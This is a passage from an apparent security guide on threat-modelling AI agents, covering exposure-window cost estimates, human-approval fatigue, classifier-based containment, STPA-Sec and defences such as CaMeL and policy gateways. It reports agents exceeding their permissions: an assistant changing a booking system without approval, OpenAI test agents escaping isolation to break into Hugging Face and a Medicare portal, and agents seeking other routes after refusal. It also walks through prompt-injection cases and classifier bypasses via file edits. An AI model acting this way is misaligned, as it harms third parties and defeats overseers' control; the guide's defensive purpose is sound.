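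Other studies tested whether models can assign threats to 5G mobile networks to the correct STRIDE category. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) reported a best accuracy of 72 percent, but the models it tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models. Larger models generally did better, but the gains were neither consistent nor large enough for reliable threat modelling. These results are weak evidence of how useful a model would be for suggesting new threats, because a wrong label matters less than a missed threat.

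The retailer could reasonably use a language model as an extra reviewer. The team should write its own list first, so that the model's answer doesn't limit what its members think of, then run the model several times and check each suggestion against the diagram. In Adamov and colleagues' test, two configurations together found more flaws than either alone.

### Which method to use

For an agent like the buyer's assistant, the most useful combination is probably to find the paths with Schneider's zones, apply STRIDE at each step, and use OWASP's ten risks as a final check. The team can save attack trees for outcomes it could not tolerate. The asset-centred method takes more work, which is easier to justify if the company trains its own models or will reuse the analysis across many agents.

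The effort ratings below are relative estimates for a small team.

| Method | Question answered | Effort | Blind spot | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE by component | What could go wrong at each part? | Medium | Attacks that cross several parts | The conventional software around an agent |
| STRIDE along a path | What could go wrong at each step? | Medium | Paths nobody has drawn | Examining a path the team has already traced |
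| OWASP agentic Top 10 | Have we forgotten a common risk? | Low | How one risk leads to another | A final check |
| OWASP multi-agent guide | What changes when agents act and communicate? | Medium | Flaws in conventional software | Systems with several agents |
| MAESTRO | Have we covered every layer? | Medium | Attacks across layers, if the team reviews each separately | Finding missing components and logs |
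| MITRE ATLAS | How would an attacker carry this out? | High across many attacks | Systems the team can't see into | Planning tests of known attacks |
| ATFAA | What kind of threat is this? | Low | Threats nobody has found yet | Reporting findings |
| Asset-centred method | What could an attacker do to each AI asset? | High at first, lower when reused | Credentials and business systems | Components the company can't inspect |
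| Attack tree | What does the attacker need, and where can we block it? | Medium for each goal | Goals nobody has considered | The few worst outcomes |
| Schneider's five zones | How could malicious text lead to a harmful action? | Medium to high | Mistakes without an attacker | The first search of an agent with tools |

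## Accounting for the speed at which agents act

An attack tree can show that an alert to the security team would stop an attack, but not whether the alert would arrive in time. Data-flow diagrams and lists of threats also leave out time. Leaving it out matters less for people, because a dishonest employee can enter only a limited number of payments in an hour. It also matters less for conventional software, which can be as fast as an agent but usually repeats steps that its developers have tested.

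An agent can cause harm with a single action. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that, without its user's approval, changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. Even if the user had read the log a minute later, the other customer would already have lost their place.

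### The exposure window

The exposure window, W, is the time from the first harmful action until the authority behind it stops working. It has three parts:

W = time to detect + time to decide + time until the authority stops working

If the agent takes r actions a minute and each one costs v, the loss has an upper limit:

loss ≤ min(cap, r × v × W)

The cap is a limit that something other than the model enforces, such as a daily maximum for refunds. If there is no cap, only r × v × W counts.

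The estimate rests on several assumptions:

- The values of r and v are the highest plausible ones. With averages, the result is an estimate of the loss and not a ceiling.
- Losses add up evenly. In practice, the first leaked customer record may do more damage than the thousandth, or a system may cope with many requests and then crash.
- Harm stops when the authority stops. This is false for stolen data, which the thief keeps.
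- The cap covers every route by which the agent can cause the loss.

The formula also breaks down when W is so short that the agent completes only one action. If that action deletes the order database, the loss is v, and a faster response doesn't reduce it. The team has to prevent such actions or make them reversible.

### The runaway accounting agent

Help Net Security reports a Mandiant case in which an accounting agent that nobody had attacked entered a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted business transactions.

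That is at least 250 calls a minute at roughly $3.33 each, or about $830 a minute. Stopping the agent after ten minutes would have limited the charges to about $8,300. This estimate is based on a full hour, although the loop lasted "less than an hour". If the loop lasted only 40 minutes, the charges were $1,250 a minute, and ten minutes would have cost $12,500. Neither estimate includes the cost of the disrupted transactions.

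The table shows how the result depends on each part of the window. The response times are hypothetical.

| Response | Detect | Decide | Authority stops | Window | Estimated charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person reacts to an alert, but the agent's token stays valid for half an hour | 2 min | 8 min | 30 min | 40 min | $33,300 |
| A person reacts to an alert, and the token stops working at once | 2 min | 8 min | 0 min | 10 min | $8,300 |
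| Software blocks the agent automatically | 1 min | 0 min | 0 min | 1 min | $830 |

With an enforced spending cap of $5,000, the first two responses would cost at most $5,000 each, and the third would still cost $830.

The team can also work backwards from the loss it is willing to accept. If the company could tolerate $1,000 in charges, the window could last no longer than $1,000 ÷ $830 a minute, or about 72 seconds. An on-call engineer is unlikely to read an alert, understand it and act in that time, so this company would need a cap or an automatic block. If the agent cost $1 a minute, the window could last more than 16 hours, which would give a person plenty of time to respond.

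### How late the first warning can be

Most of the time available to respond can pass before anyone detects a problem. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes two cases in which the first warning came from a credit card.

In one incident, an operator gave an agent full AWS access and a deadline for scanning DN42, a hobbyist computer network. The agent chose five large servers, then repeatedly created copies of the whole set-up. The operator noticed a day later, after a charge of $6,531.30, which AWS reduced to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the work.

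In the other incident, attackers stole access keys from a three-person agency whose AWS bill was usually $10 to $15 a month. The attackers spent $14,000 in a day on calls to Claude models. The agency's chatbot was not at fault, but the theft shows that someone who steals an AI application's key can spend as quickly as a runaway agent.

AWS budget alerts use billing data that can be up to 24 hours old, while the activity log records a new server or a call to a model within minutes. In the DN42 case, costs averaged about $4.50 a minute, so an operator who had acted on a log alert after ten minutes might have lost about $45. The loss would probably have been smaller than that, because the agent kept adding servers and so the first minutes cost the least.

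Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) recommends watching for suspicious sequences of tool calls, such as a database query followed immediately by a call to an outside service, and for sudden changes in an agent's token use. For the accounting agent, simply counting calls per minute would probably have been enough.

### Stopping an agent and revoking its authority

Stopping an agent ends its running process, while revoking its authority makes other systems refuse its credentials. A response plan needs both because neither has the other's effect.

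| What the responder does | What may continue |
|---|---|
| Stops the agent but leaves its tokens valid | A sub-agent, or a thief with a copy, uses the tokens |
| Revokes the tokens but leaves the agent running | Jobs already under way finish, and the agent tries another route |
| Does both | Servers that the agent started keep running, and scheduled payments still go out |

The agent's search for another route is normal behaviour. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for alternatives after a refusal. In the DN42 case, the operator would also have had to delete the servers, which would have kept costing money after the agent and its credentials were gone.

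OpenAI therefore adds steps to contain the affected tool or destination and to check whether any data left the company. It recommends that, before giving an agent broad autonomy, a company run drills, including one with a compromised tool and one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

A drill can supply real values for W. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes measuring how long a person takes to acknowledge a request for help and then to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. The time to gain control is more useful than the time to acknowledge, because an engineer may acknowledge an alert from a phone within seconds and then need 20 minutes to find the right account. The retailer could run its drill both at night and during office hours and use the slower result.

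### Human approval at volume

Asking a person to approve an action in advance avoids the exposure window, because the action waits for the decision. This works only if the person notices what is wrong with the request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people reject dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a model that judges whether each action is safe. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the software replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. The testers rejected it in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

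The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose own work was at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default. The decline within a session is harder to dismiss, although testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest.

In real use, Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent submits. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users may also reject more plans because a plan is easier to judge than a command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

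*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore treat a tired user's clicks as a sign of trust and request approval less often.

The wording of approval prompts also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed actions without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect on files. For example, a request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it may authorise any code in the script. These were all reports of damage, so they don't show how often approval works.

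Asking a reviewer to approve more actions can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request. In the model, safety is highest when the agent refers only some of its actions to the reviewer. Beyond that point, each extra request reduces the reviewer's attention to the others. The result comes from a simulation, not a study of people, so a company can't use it to determine how many requests are too many. But a rough calculation can rule out some designs. If an agent sends 500 requests a day and each needs 30 seconds of review, the reviewer spends more than four hours a day on them.

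Reducing approval prompts helps only if the important ones remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. Its agents completed all 97 harmless tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark with an average of 0.75 prompts per task, although simulated approvers answered the prompts. The paper adds that limiting repeated requests gives an attacker fewer chances, but a fallible person still decides each remaining request.

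A company can test its own reviewers much as Anthropic did. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve most of them, the team should assess the agent as if it had no approval step.

### Automatic containment and false alarms

Software can block an action in far less time than a person needs to read about it. In Anthropic's study, the auto mode classifier blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053). Its success rate did not fall as sessions grew longer.

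Results from other tests are more mixed. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then strengthened it. The share of all the examples that the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But without auto mode, only 0.09 percent of attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded on average, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to prevent.

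Ambiguous cases are harder to judge. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a stress test with 128 ambiguous server-administration scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81 percent of the actions it should have stopped. Many risky changes were made through file edits, which bypassed the classifier. Anthropic's 89 percent figure concerned clearly dangerous commands, so the two figures aren't comparable. A company should expect its own agents to face both ambiguous and clearly dangerous cases.

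Auto mode also depends on people, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The person who takes over may have to judge the actions that the classifier flagged as most suspicious, possibly late in a long session.

Even a low rate of false alarms can cause many interruptions, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose the retailer's agents take 10,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector that blocks 89 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones would stop about nine harmful actions and 100 harmless ones. Staff who see 11 false alarms for every real one may soon ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

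False alarms can also do direct harm. Blocking one email delays a customer, but shutting down an agent halfway through a batch of payments could leave the accounts inconsistent. An attacker who learned what triggers the shutdown could disable the agent at will.

The team can compare the two costs. Let p be the probability that an alarm is real, D the loss that an immediate stop would prevent, and F the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping automatically is worthwhile if:

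p × D > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (D + F)

For the accounting agent, waiting ten minutes for a person would cost about $8,300. If an unnecessary pause cost $500, pausing the agent would make sense whenever an alarm had more than about a 6 percent chance of being real. If an unnecessary pause also cost $8,300, the threshold would rise to 50 percent. The company can lower the cost of an unnecessary pause by pausing one tool instead of the whole agent, which justifies acting on weaker evidence.

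OpenAI recommends limiting automated responses to clearly bounded containment actions that the company has approved beforehand, and leaving serious or ambiguous cases to people. If a serious case develops faster than people can respond, a temporary pause could hold the agent until someone decides.

### STPA-Sec

The exposure window estimates the harm from a slow response, but it doesn't help the team find out how a response can fail. For that, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) and its security extension, STPA-Sec. Their reason is that an agent's risks often come from interactions between models, people, tools and safeguards.

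STPA comes from safety engineering, where analysts use it for aircraft and autonomous vehicles. It treats a system as a set of controllers that give orders and receive feedback. The analysis has four steps:

1. List the losses the company wants to avoid and the hazards, or dangerous conditions, that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what can direct each part and what feedback comes back.
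3. For each control action, ask whether it could do harm by being missing, wrong, mistimed or too long or too short.
4. Find possible causes for each unsafe control action and write a requirement that prevents it.

STPA-Sec also considers causes that an attacker creates deliberately. The method is useful here because two of the questions in its third step concern time. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) uses the same four categories and treats wrong order as a type of bad timing.

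### One approval loop

The retailer's buying assistant illustrates the method. It drafts messages to suppliers, and the buyer approves each one. There are two losses to avoid: a supplier learning the retailer's price limit, and stock running out because an order went out late.

In the control structure, the assistant sends a draft to the harness, which holds it and shows the buyer an approval prompt. The buyer approves or rejects the draft, and the harness passes an approved message to the mail server. The prompt is the buyer's only feedback before the message goes out. The table shows the analysis of the approval.

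| How the approval is unsafe | Example | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | An urgent order waits for days | The buyer is on holiday | The harness passes unanswered requests to a deputy |
| Wrong | The buyer approves a message that reveals the price limit | The prompt shows only the name "Anna", or a supplier's hidden instructions shaped the draft | The prompt shows the full address and any confidential source |
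| Mistimed | The assistant changes the draft after the buyer approves it | The harness records approval of the task and not of the exact message | Any change cancels the approval |
| Too long | One approval covers the next 20 messages | The buyer clicked "don't ask again" | Each approval covers one message |

The second row includes an honest mistake (the message to the wrong Anna) and a deliberate attack by the supplier. An STPA-Sec analysis finds both by starting from the same unsafe approval, and one requirement reduces the risk of each.

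The team should analyse the harness and the security team in the same way. For example, the security team's order to revoke the assistant's access could be missing because an alert arrived at night, wrong because it named another agent's credential, or late because the message had already gone. The order could also stop working too soon if the harness automatically requests a new token.

STPA-Sec doesn't supply numbers. For example, the rule "The harness passes unanswered requests to a deputy" needs a time limit, and the exposure window can help the team choose one. STPA-Sec also takes more effort than a checklist, so it is better suited to a few important control loops than to every tool call.

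### Studies of STPA on systems built with language models

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA, without the security extension, to a calendar agent with three tools, which let it list events, change them and send email. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease for the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues.

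The researchers asked what each person affected by the agent would value, turned those values into losses, and derived two requirements. Notifications must not include private details unless the user authorises them, and the agent must promptly notify everyone attending a changed event. The researchers then wrote these requirements as rules that software outside the model could enforce. Each rule blocks a flow of data, requires an action, allows an action without asking the user, or requires the user's confirmation. The user therefore sees a prompt only when a decision could lead to a real loss.

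Doshi and colleagues tested the rules on a formal model of the system. Without the rules, an automated search quickly found ways for private data to leak. It found none within the limits of the search after the researchers added the rules, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The results are preliminary because the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

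The example also shows how an analysis can leave out time. The agent is required to notify people "promptly", but the rule requires only that the emails directly follow the change. An agent could obey the rule and still send the first email an hour later.

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to a system whose language models call APIs. Its more detailed checklist separates actions taken in the wrong order from those taken at the wrong time, and actions that last too long from those that stop too early. The researchers used language models to help work through the checklist, and people could then review the findings.

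*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to an AI-assisted hazard-analysis tool. It found, among other problems, that the tool could email a report before anyone had resolved its validation errors, and that someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the system description. A team that uses a language model to produce its threat model should check for the same problems.

These studies show that STPA can produce specific, testable requirements for systems built with language models. They provide weaker support for using STPA-Sec on agents in companies, which the Five Eyes guidance recommends.

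### From action to discovery to notice

Two incidents in 2026 show that detection can be slow and that an outside organisation can learn about an agent's actions long after they happened. Both occurred while OpenAI was testing models internally, so they don't represent ordinary company deployments.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates.

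| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages between agents and unauthorised internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an internal outage |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the affected server, and agents regain internet access |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible |
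| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI took nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers to realise that its agents were responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI. Four days later, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. In that conversation, the companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

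Hugging Face responded faster, ending the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a secondary account, reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That is fewer than three actions a minute, compared with at least 250 for the accounting agent, but the total was higher because the agents had days instead of an hour.

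The delay at OpenAI was partly due to a failure of feedback, which analysts using STPA would look for. One team had seen warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or its significance. They removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, then resumed the tests.

The other incident took much longer to come to light. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* date the access to 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August and emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September.

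| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| From access to OpenAI's internal record | Up to 54 days |
| From the record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to Services Australia reading it | Almost 36 hours |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office learning of the incident | 9 days |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, so its figure differs from these intervals by one day. It adds that Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and took five days to report the incident to the national cyber security centre.

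OpenAI said its delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that it was better to notify people even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might not have come to light without OpenAI's email.

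OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. But others may still have been able to exploit the weakness it used until Services Australia learned of it. Notifying the affected organisation therefore matters even after an agent has stopped, because the organisation may still have a flaw to fix or a stolen credential to replace.

A company estimating its exposure window should base the detection time on its own logs and drills rather than assume that a supplier will alert it. It should also have supplier notices sent to an address that someone monitors at weekends. Services Australia, for example, read OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and began checking the reported weakness on Monday.

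## Turning threats into controls and testing them

An alert can reach the security team minutes after an agent has done harm, and a supplier's notice can take weeks. The most valuable controls therefore stop a harmful action before it completes.

### Where to put a control

For each path to a consequential action, the team should name an independent boundary close to where the action takes effect. Actions are consequential if they are costly, external, regulated or hard to reverse. A boundary is independent if something outside the model enforces it, so that it limits the action whatever the model outputs.

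A control placed close to an effect covers more of the routes to it. Suppose the retailer wants to cap refunds at £500 a day. A cap in the payment service would apply to the operations assistant, the refund agent and any script that calls the service directly, while a cap in the operations assistant's harness would apply only to that assistant. OpenAI likewise recommends that payment systems enforce thresholds, that repository protections block unsafe code changes, and that outbound network controls keep sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations.

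The drawback is that such a control may have little information about the task. The payment service can check the amount and the account, but not whether the customer's parcel went missing. A check in the harness or a gateway can compare the refund with the customer's request, so it is worth adding. It shouldn't replace the cap, because a call that bypasses the gateway also bypasses the check.

If the team can't name a boundary, it can remove the tool, narrow the agent's access, or ask a named manager to accept the risk. An instruction telling the model not to do something doesn't count as a boundary, because malicious text may override it.

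### The coding-agent example

OpenAI illustrates the rule with a developer who asks a coding agent to fix a parser bug in a private repository. The agent is allowed to read the code, run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but not to bypass security controls or put code into production. However, the repository contains instructions for the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test.

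The table shows how the boundaries could limit each attempt if the retailer's coding agent met the same text and tried to comply.

| What the agent attempts | Boundary | What actually happens |
|---|---|---|
| Installs the unapproved package | The package registry serves only approved packages | The installation fails |
| Disables the security test | The repository refuses to merge code that has not passed the test | The change stays in a draft |
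| Merges its own change | The agent's credential covers drafts only | The repository rejects the merge |
| Sends code to an outside server | The container's network rules | The connection fails, and the log records it |

The agent may still waste time or propose harmful code, but the code does not reach production. OpenAI describes this distinction between attempted and completed actions as the purpose of the threat model. The retailer should count attempts to see how often hostile text gets past the model, and completed actions to see whether the boundaries work.

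The boundary in the second row is independent only if the agent has no write access to the boundary's settings, a condition that teams can easily overlook. If the rule requiring the security test is in a file that the agent can edit, the same draft could remove both the test and the rule.

### Comparing the main controls

Published evidence for most defences is thin. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) reviewed 98 sources and found 660 cases in which a source linked a safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these pairs (42 percent) had been tested. They rated the protection as strong in 32 of those, partial in 107 and limited in 139. The ratings reflect what researchers chose to study, so they don't give the odds that a control will work in a particular company. They do suggest that a company should test a control itself before relying on it.

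| Control | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filters and model training | Many known or crude injections | New wording and persistent attackers | False alarms |
| Approval gates | Serious actions that look wrong to a reviewer | Harm that the request does not reveal | Delay and staff time |
| Sandboxes and outbound network limits | Access to other files, systems and destinations | Misuse of the access the agent needs | Upkeep, and blocked research |
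| Policy checks on each tool call | Actions and combinations outside the policy | Harmful actions that the policy allows | Policy writing, and some failed tasks |
| Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions | New actions that malicious text requests | False data in a planned action | More failed tasks, and few ready products |

Filters and training are easy to add and reduce the number of attacks that reach the other controls, but they depend on a model recognising an attack. OpenAI classes a model's review as advisory and warns against relying on an advisory check alone to prevent an effect that must never happen automatically.

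Approval gates fail when reviewers are tired, but even an alert reviewer can be misled. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent may give a misleading reason for its request or spread a dangerous change over several harmless-looking steps. The reviewer therefore needs to see the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. McKerchar adds that the agent must not be able to fake or reuse an approval. He recommends passkeys that tie a person's fingerprint or face check to a specific request, and suggests a chat message with a unique code as a simpler start.

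Many harnesses come with a sandbox, but McKerchar warns that most leave it off by default. He also points out that a sandbox doesn't stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately holds. If the support agent may read addresses and send email, it can email someone's address to a fraudster without leaving its sandbox.

Keeping credentials outside the sandbox helps only if the agent cannot choose where they go. McKerchar describes a proxy that adds the secret key to each web request the agent writes. A misled agent could address a request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would still add the key. He therefore recommends "sealed" tools for the most sensitive services. The agent chooses the tool and fills in a few fields, and a separate program writes the request and sends it to a fixed address. Because the agent can no longer write its own requests, someone has to define a tool for each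 new use.

Security software on the host machine can detect an agent that starts an unfamiliar program or reads stored passwords. It is much less likely to detect an agent that deletes the wrong folder with an ordinary command, and it can't monitor an agent that runs entirely on a supplier's servers.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that does well against a fixed list of attacks can still fail against a person who studies it. McKerchar reports that Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against prompt injection in October 2025, and that human attackers achieved a 100 percent bypass rate. This figure doesn't include how many attempts the attackers needed, so it is better evidence of what a determined person can do than of the risk from a single email.

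Results from 2026 suggest that newer models resist most attempts but not all. Muruaga cites two tests of leading models. In one, run by Gray Swan, attackers made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and had some success against every model, at rates from 0.5 to 8.5 percent. If the attempts were spread evenly, attackers succeeded about 100 times against even the most resistant model. In the other test, a benchmark called TRAP, attacks succeeded 13 to 43 percent of the time across six models. The difference shows how much success rates depend on the attacks and tasks that testers choose.

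A model can also resist every attack in a fixed test. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) ran 949 attack cases against GPT-5.5 without any added defence, and none succeeded. They caution that stronger, adaptive attacks might still work. Even for attacks like those in the test, their 95 percent confidence interval allows a true success rate of up to 0.4 percent.

### Why a low success rate is not safety

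If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent success rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The table shows the same calculation for that rate, the lowest and highest rates in Gray Swan's test, and the 0.09 percent average that Anthropic reported for its latest models.

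| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. An average success rate of 1 percent could mean that every malicious email has a 1 percent chance of working, or that one email in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, resending a failed email never helps, but an attacker who has found the right wording needs to send it only once. Attackers also learn from failures, so their later attempts may be better than their first.

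The retailer can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how many messages each sender can submit and blocking anyone who sends a suspicious one. These measures help more against a lone fraudster than against many senders or text on a web page that the agent visits repeatedly. If a successful attack could empty a bank account, the payment system needs a boundary even if attacks rarely succeed.

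### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) keeps malicious text away from the model that chooses actions, so security depends less on that model's ability to resist it. CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). In this pattern, one model plans and has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second model with no tools reads that text.

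Suppose a buyer at the retailer asks an assistant to find the delivery date in a packaging supplier's latest email and send it to Priya in the warehouse. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model reads the buyer's request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts a date and sends the date to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model does not see it.
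3. The interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which returns a date.
4. The interpreter labels the date with its source and the people who may read it.
5. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks the tool, the recipient and the labels against the retailer's policy, then allows or refuses the call.

If the supplier's email contains an instruction to search for the retailer's price limit, the plan does not change, because the program contains no such search. The reading model might follow the instruction, but it has no search tool.

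The supplier can still lie about the date. A more serious problem arises if the plan takes the recipient from untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the program looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel and then sends him a message. Anyone who can post in that channel could supply a different address. The plan would run exactly as written, so only the policy check in the last step could stop the message.

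Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* welcomed the 2025 CaMeL paper as an exception to two and a half years of little progress. Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise the original tests on the AgentDojo benchmark, in which CaMeL was much more secure than filtering the available tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request after it. The loss in completed tasks was comparatively modest.

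### What researchers have built and found since

Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which included a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinator treated the records as untrusted but put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as trusted instructions, so its planning model read the planted text and added the email to its plan.

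The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, divides each request that one agent sends another into two parts, one for instructions and one for anything that came from a tool. The interpreter enforces the separation, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the tool part.

They tested both versions on five models, with 949 attack cases for each. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Older models account for most of the improvement. Without CaMeL, the attack success rate was 36.1 percent for GPT-4.1, 1.5 percent for Claude Fable 5, and zero for GPT-5.5. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results measure only how well the design protects the plan.

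On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL's reduction was 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL's was a further 0.85. One reason is that the planning model must write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it. Getting reasonable results required adding a full description of each tool's output format.

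Some tasks don't fit the design at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out that a planning model can't plan actions that only the untrusted text specifies. If a developer asks an agent to follow the installation steps on a web page, the agent has to read that page to know what to do.

CaMeL's guarantee also has gaps. An attacker's data can influence which planned branch a program follows, although it can't add a new one. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that neither CaMeL nor FIDES, a similar system, gives a sound guarantee for arbitrary programs that agents write.

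CaMeL checks its policy when a tool call is about to run, so it may detect a problem only after most of the task is complete. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. For example, a security team might require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. The checker rejects a plan without that step and shows the planning model which sequence of steps would break the rule, so that the model can revise the plan. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

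These are research systems, so a company that wants this protection now will probably have to apply the idea by hand. For instance, the retailer could write a fixed program for delivery dates and use a model only to extract the date, with no access to tools.

### What a policy gateway guarantees

A policy gateway is easier to add to an existing agent. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which holds the credentials for the target system and decides whether to forward the call. If the gateway works and is the only route to that system, it blocks every call the policy forbids, even if an attacker fully controls the model.

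He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, examine what can go wrong after somebody has approved an action. The agent might change the details, use the same approval twice, or repeat the action because it never received a reply. Their gateway would handle an approved £80 refund for order 5512 as follows:

1. A trusted service issues a signed permission for exactly £80 on order 5512.
2. The agent presents the permission with its request. The gateway refuses the request if the amount, the order or the agent's identity differs.
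3. The gateway marks the permission as used in a shared record before it contacts the payment service.
4. If the reply gets lost, the gateway records the result as unknown and keeps the permission marked as used.

After a lost reply, someone has to check whether the refund went through before issuing a new permission. This may delay a customer's refund, but it prevents an automatic second payment.

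He and Yu tested the shared record with 6,560 attempts to use 82 permissions, many of them simultaneous. Each permission worked exactly once. When they sent the gateway 32 copies of one request at once, only one took effect. The gateway also rejected forged approvals and requests with changed details. The tests used a simulated target and ran on a single computer, so they support the logic of the design but don't show how it would perform in a large company.

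The guarantee depends on several parts that an attacker must not control:

- the people and software that write the policy and issue permissions
- the signing keys and the shared record
- the gateway and the service that supplies its credentials
- any check that the target system has to make itself

The agent must also have no way around the gateway, such as an old administrator password on its machine or a second connector to the payment service. In He and Yu's simulation, the three direct routes they tried to the target all failed, but they note that a company would have to find and restrict every route.

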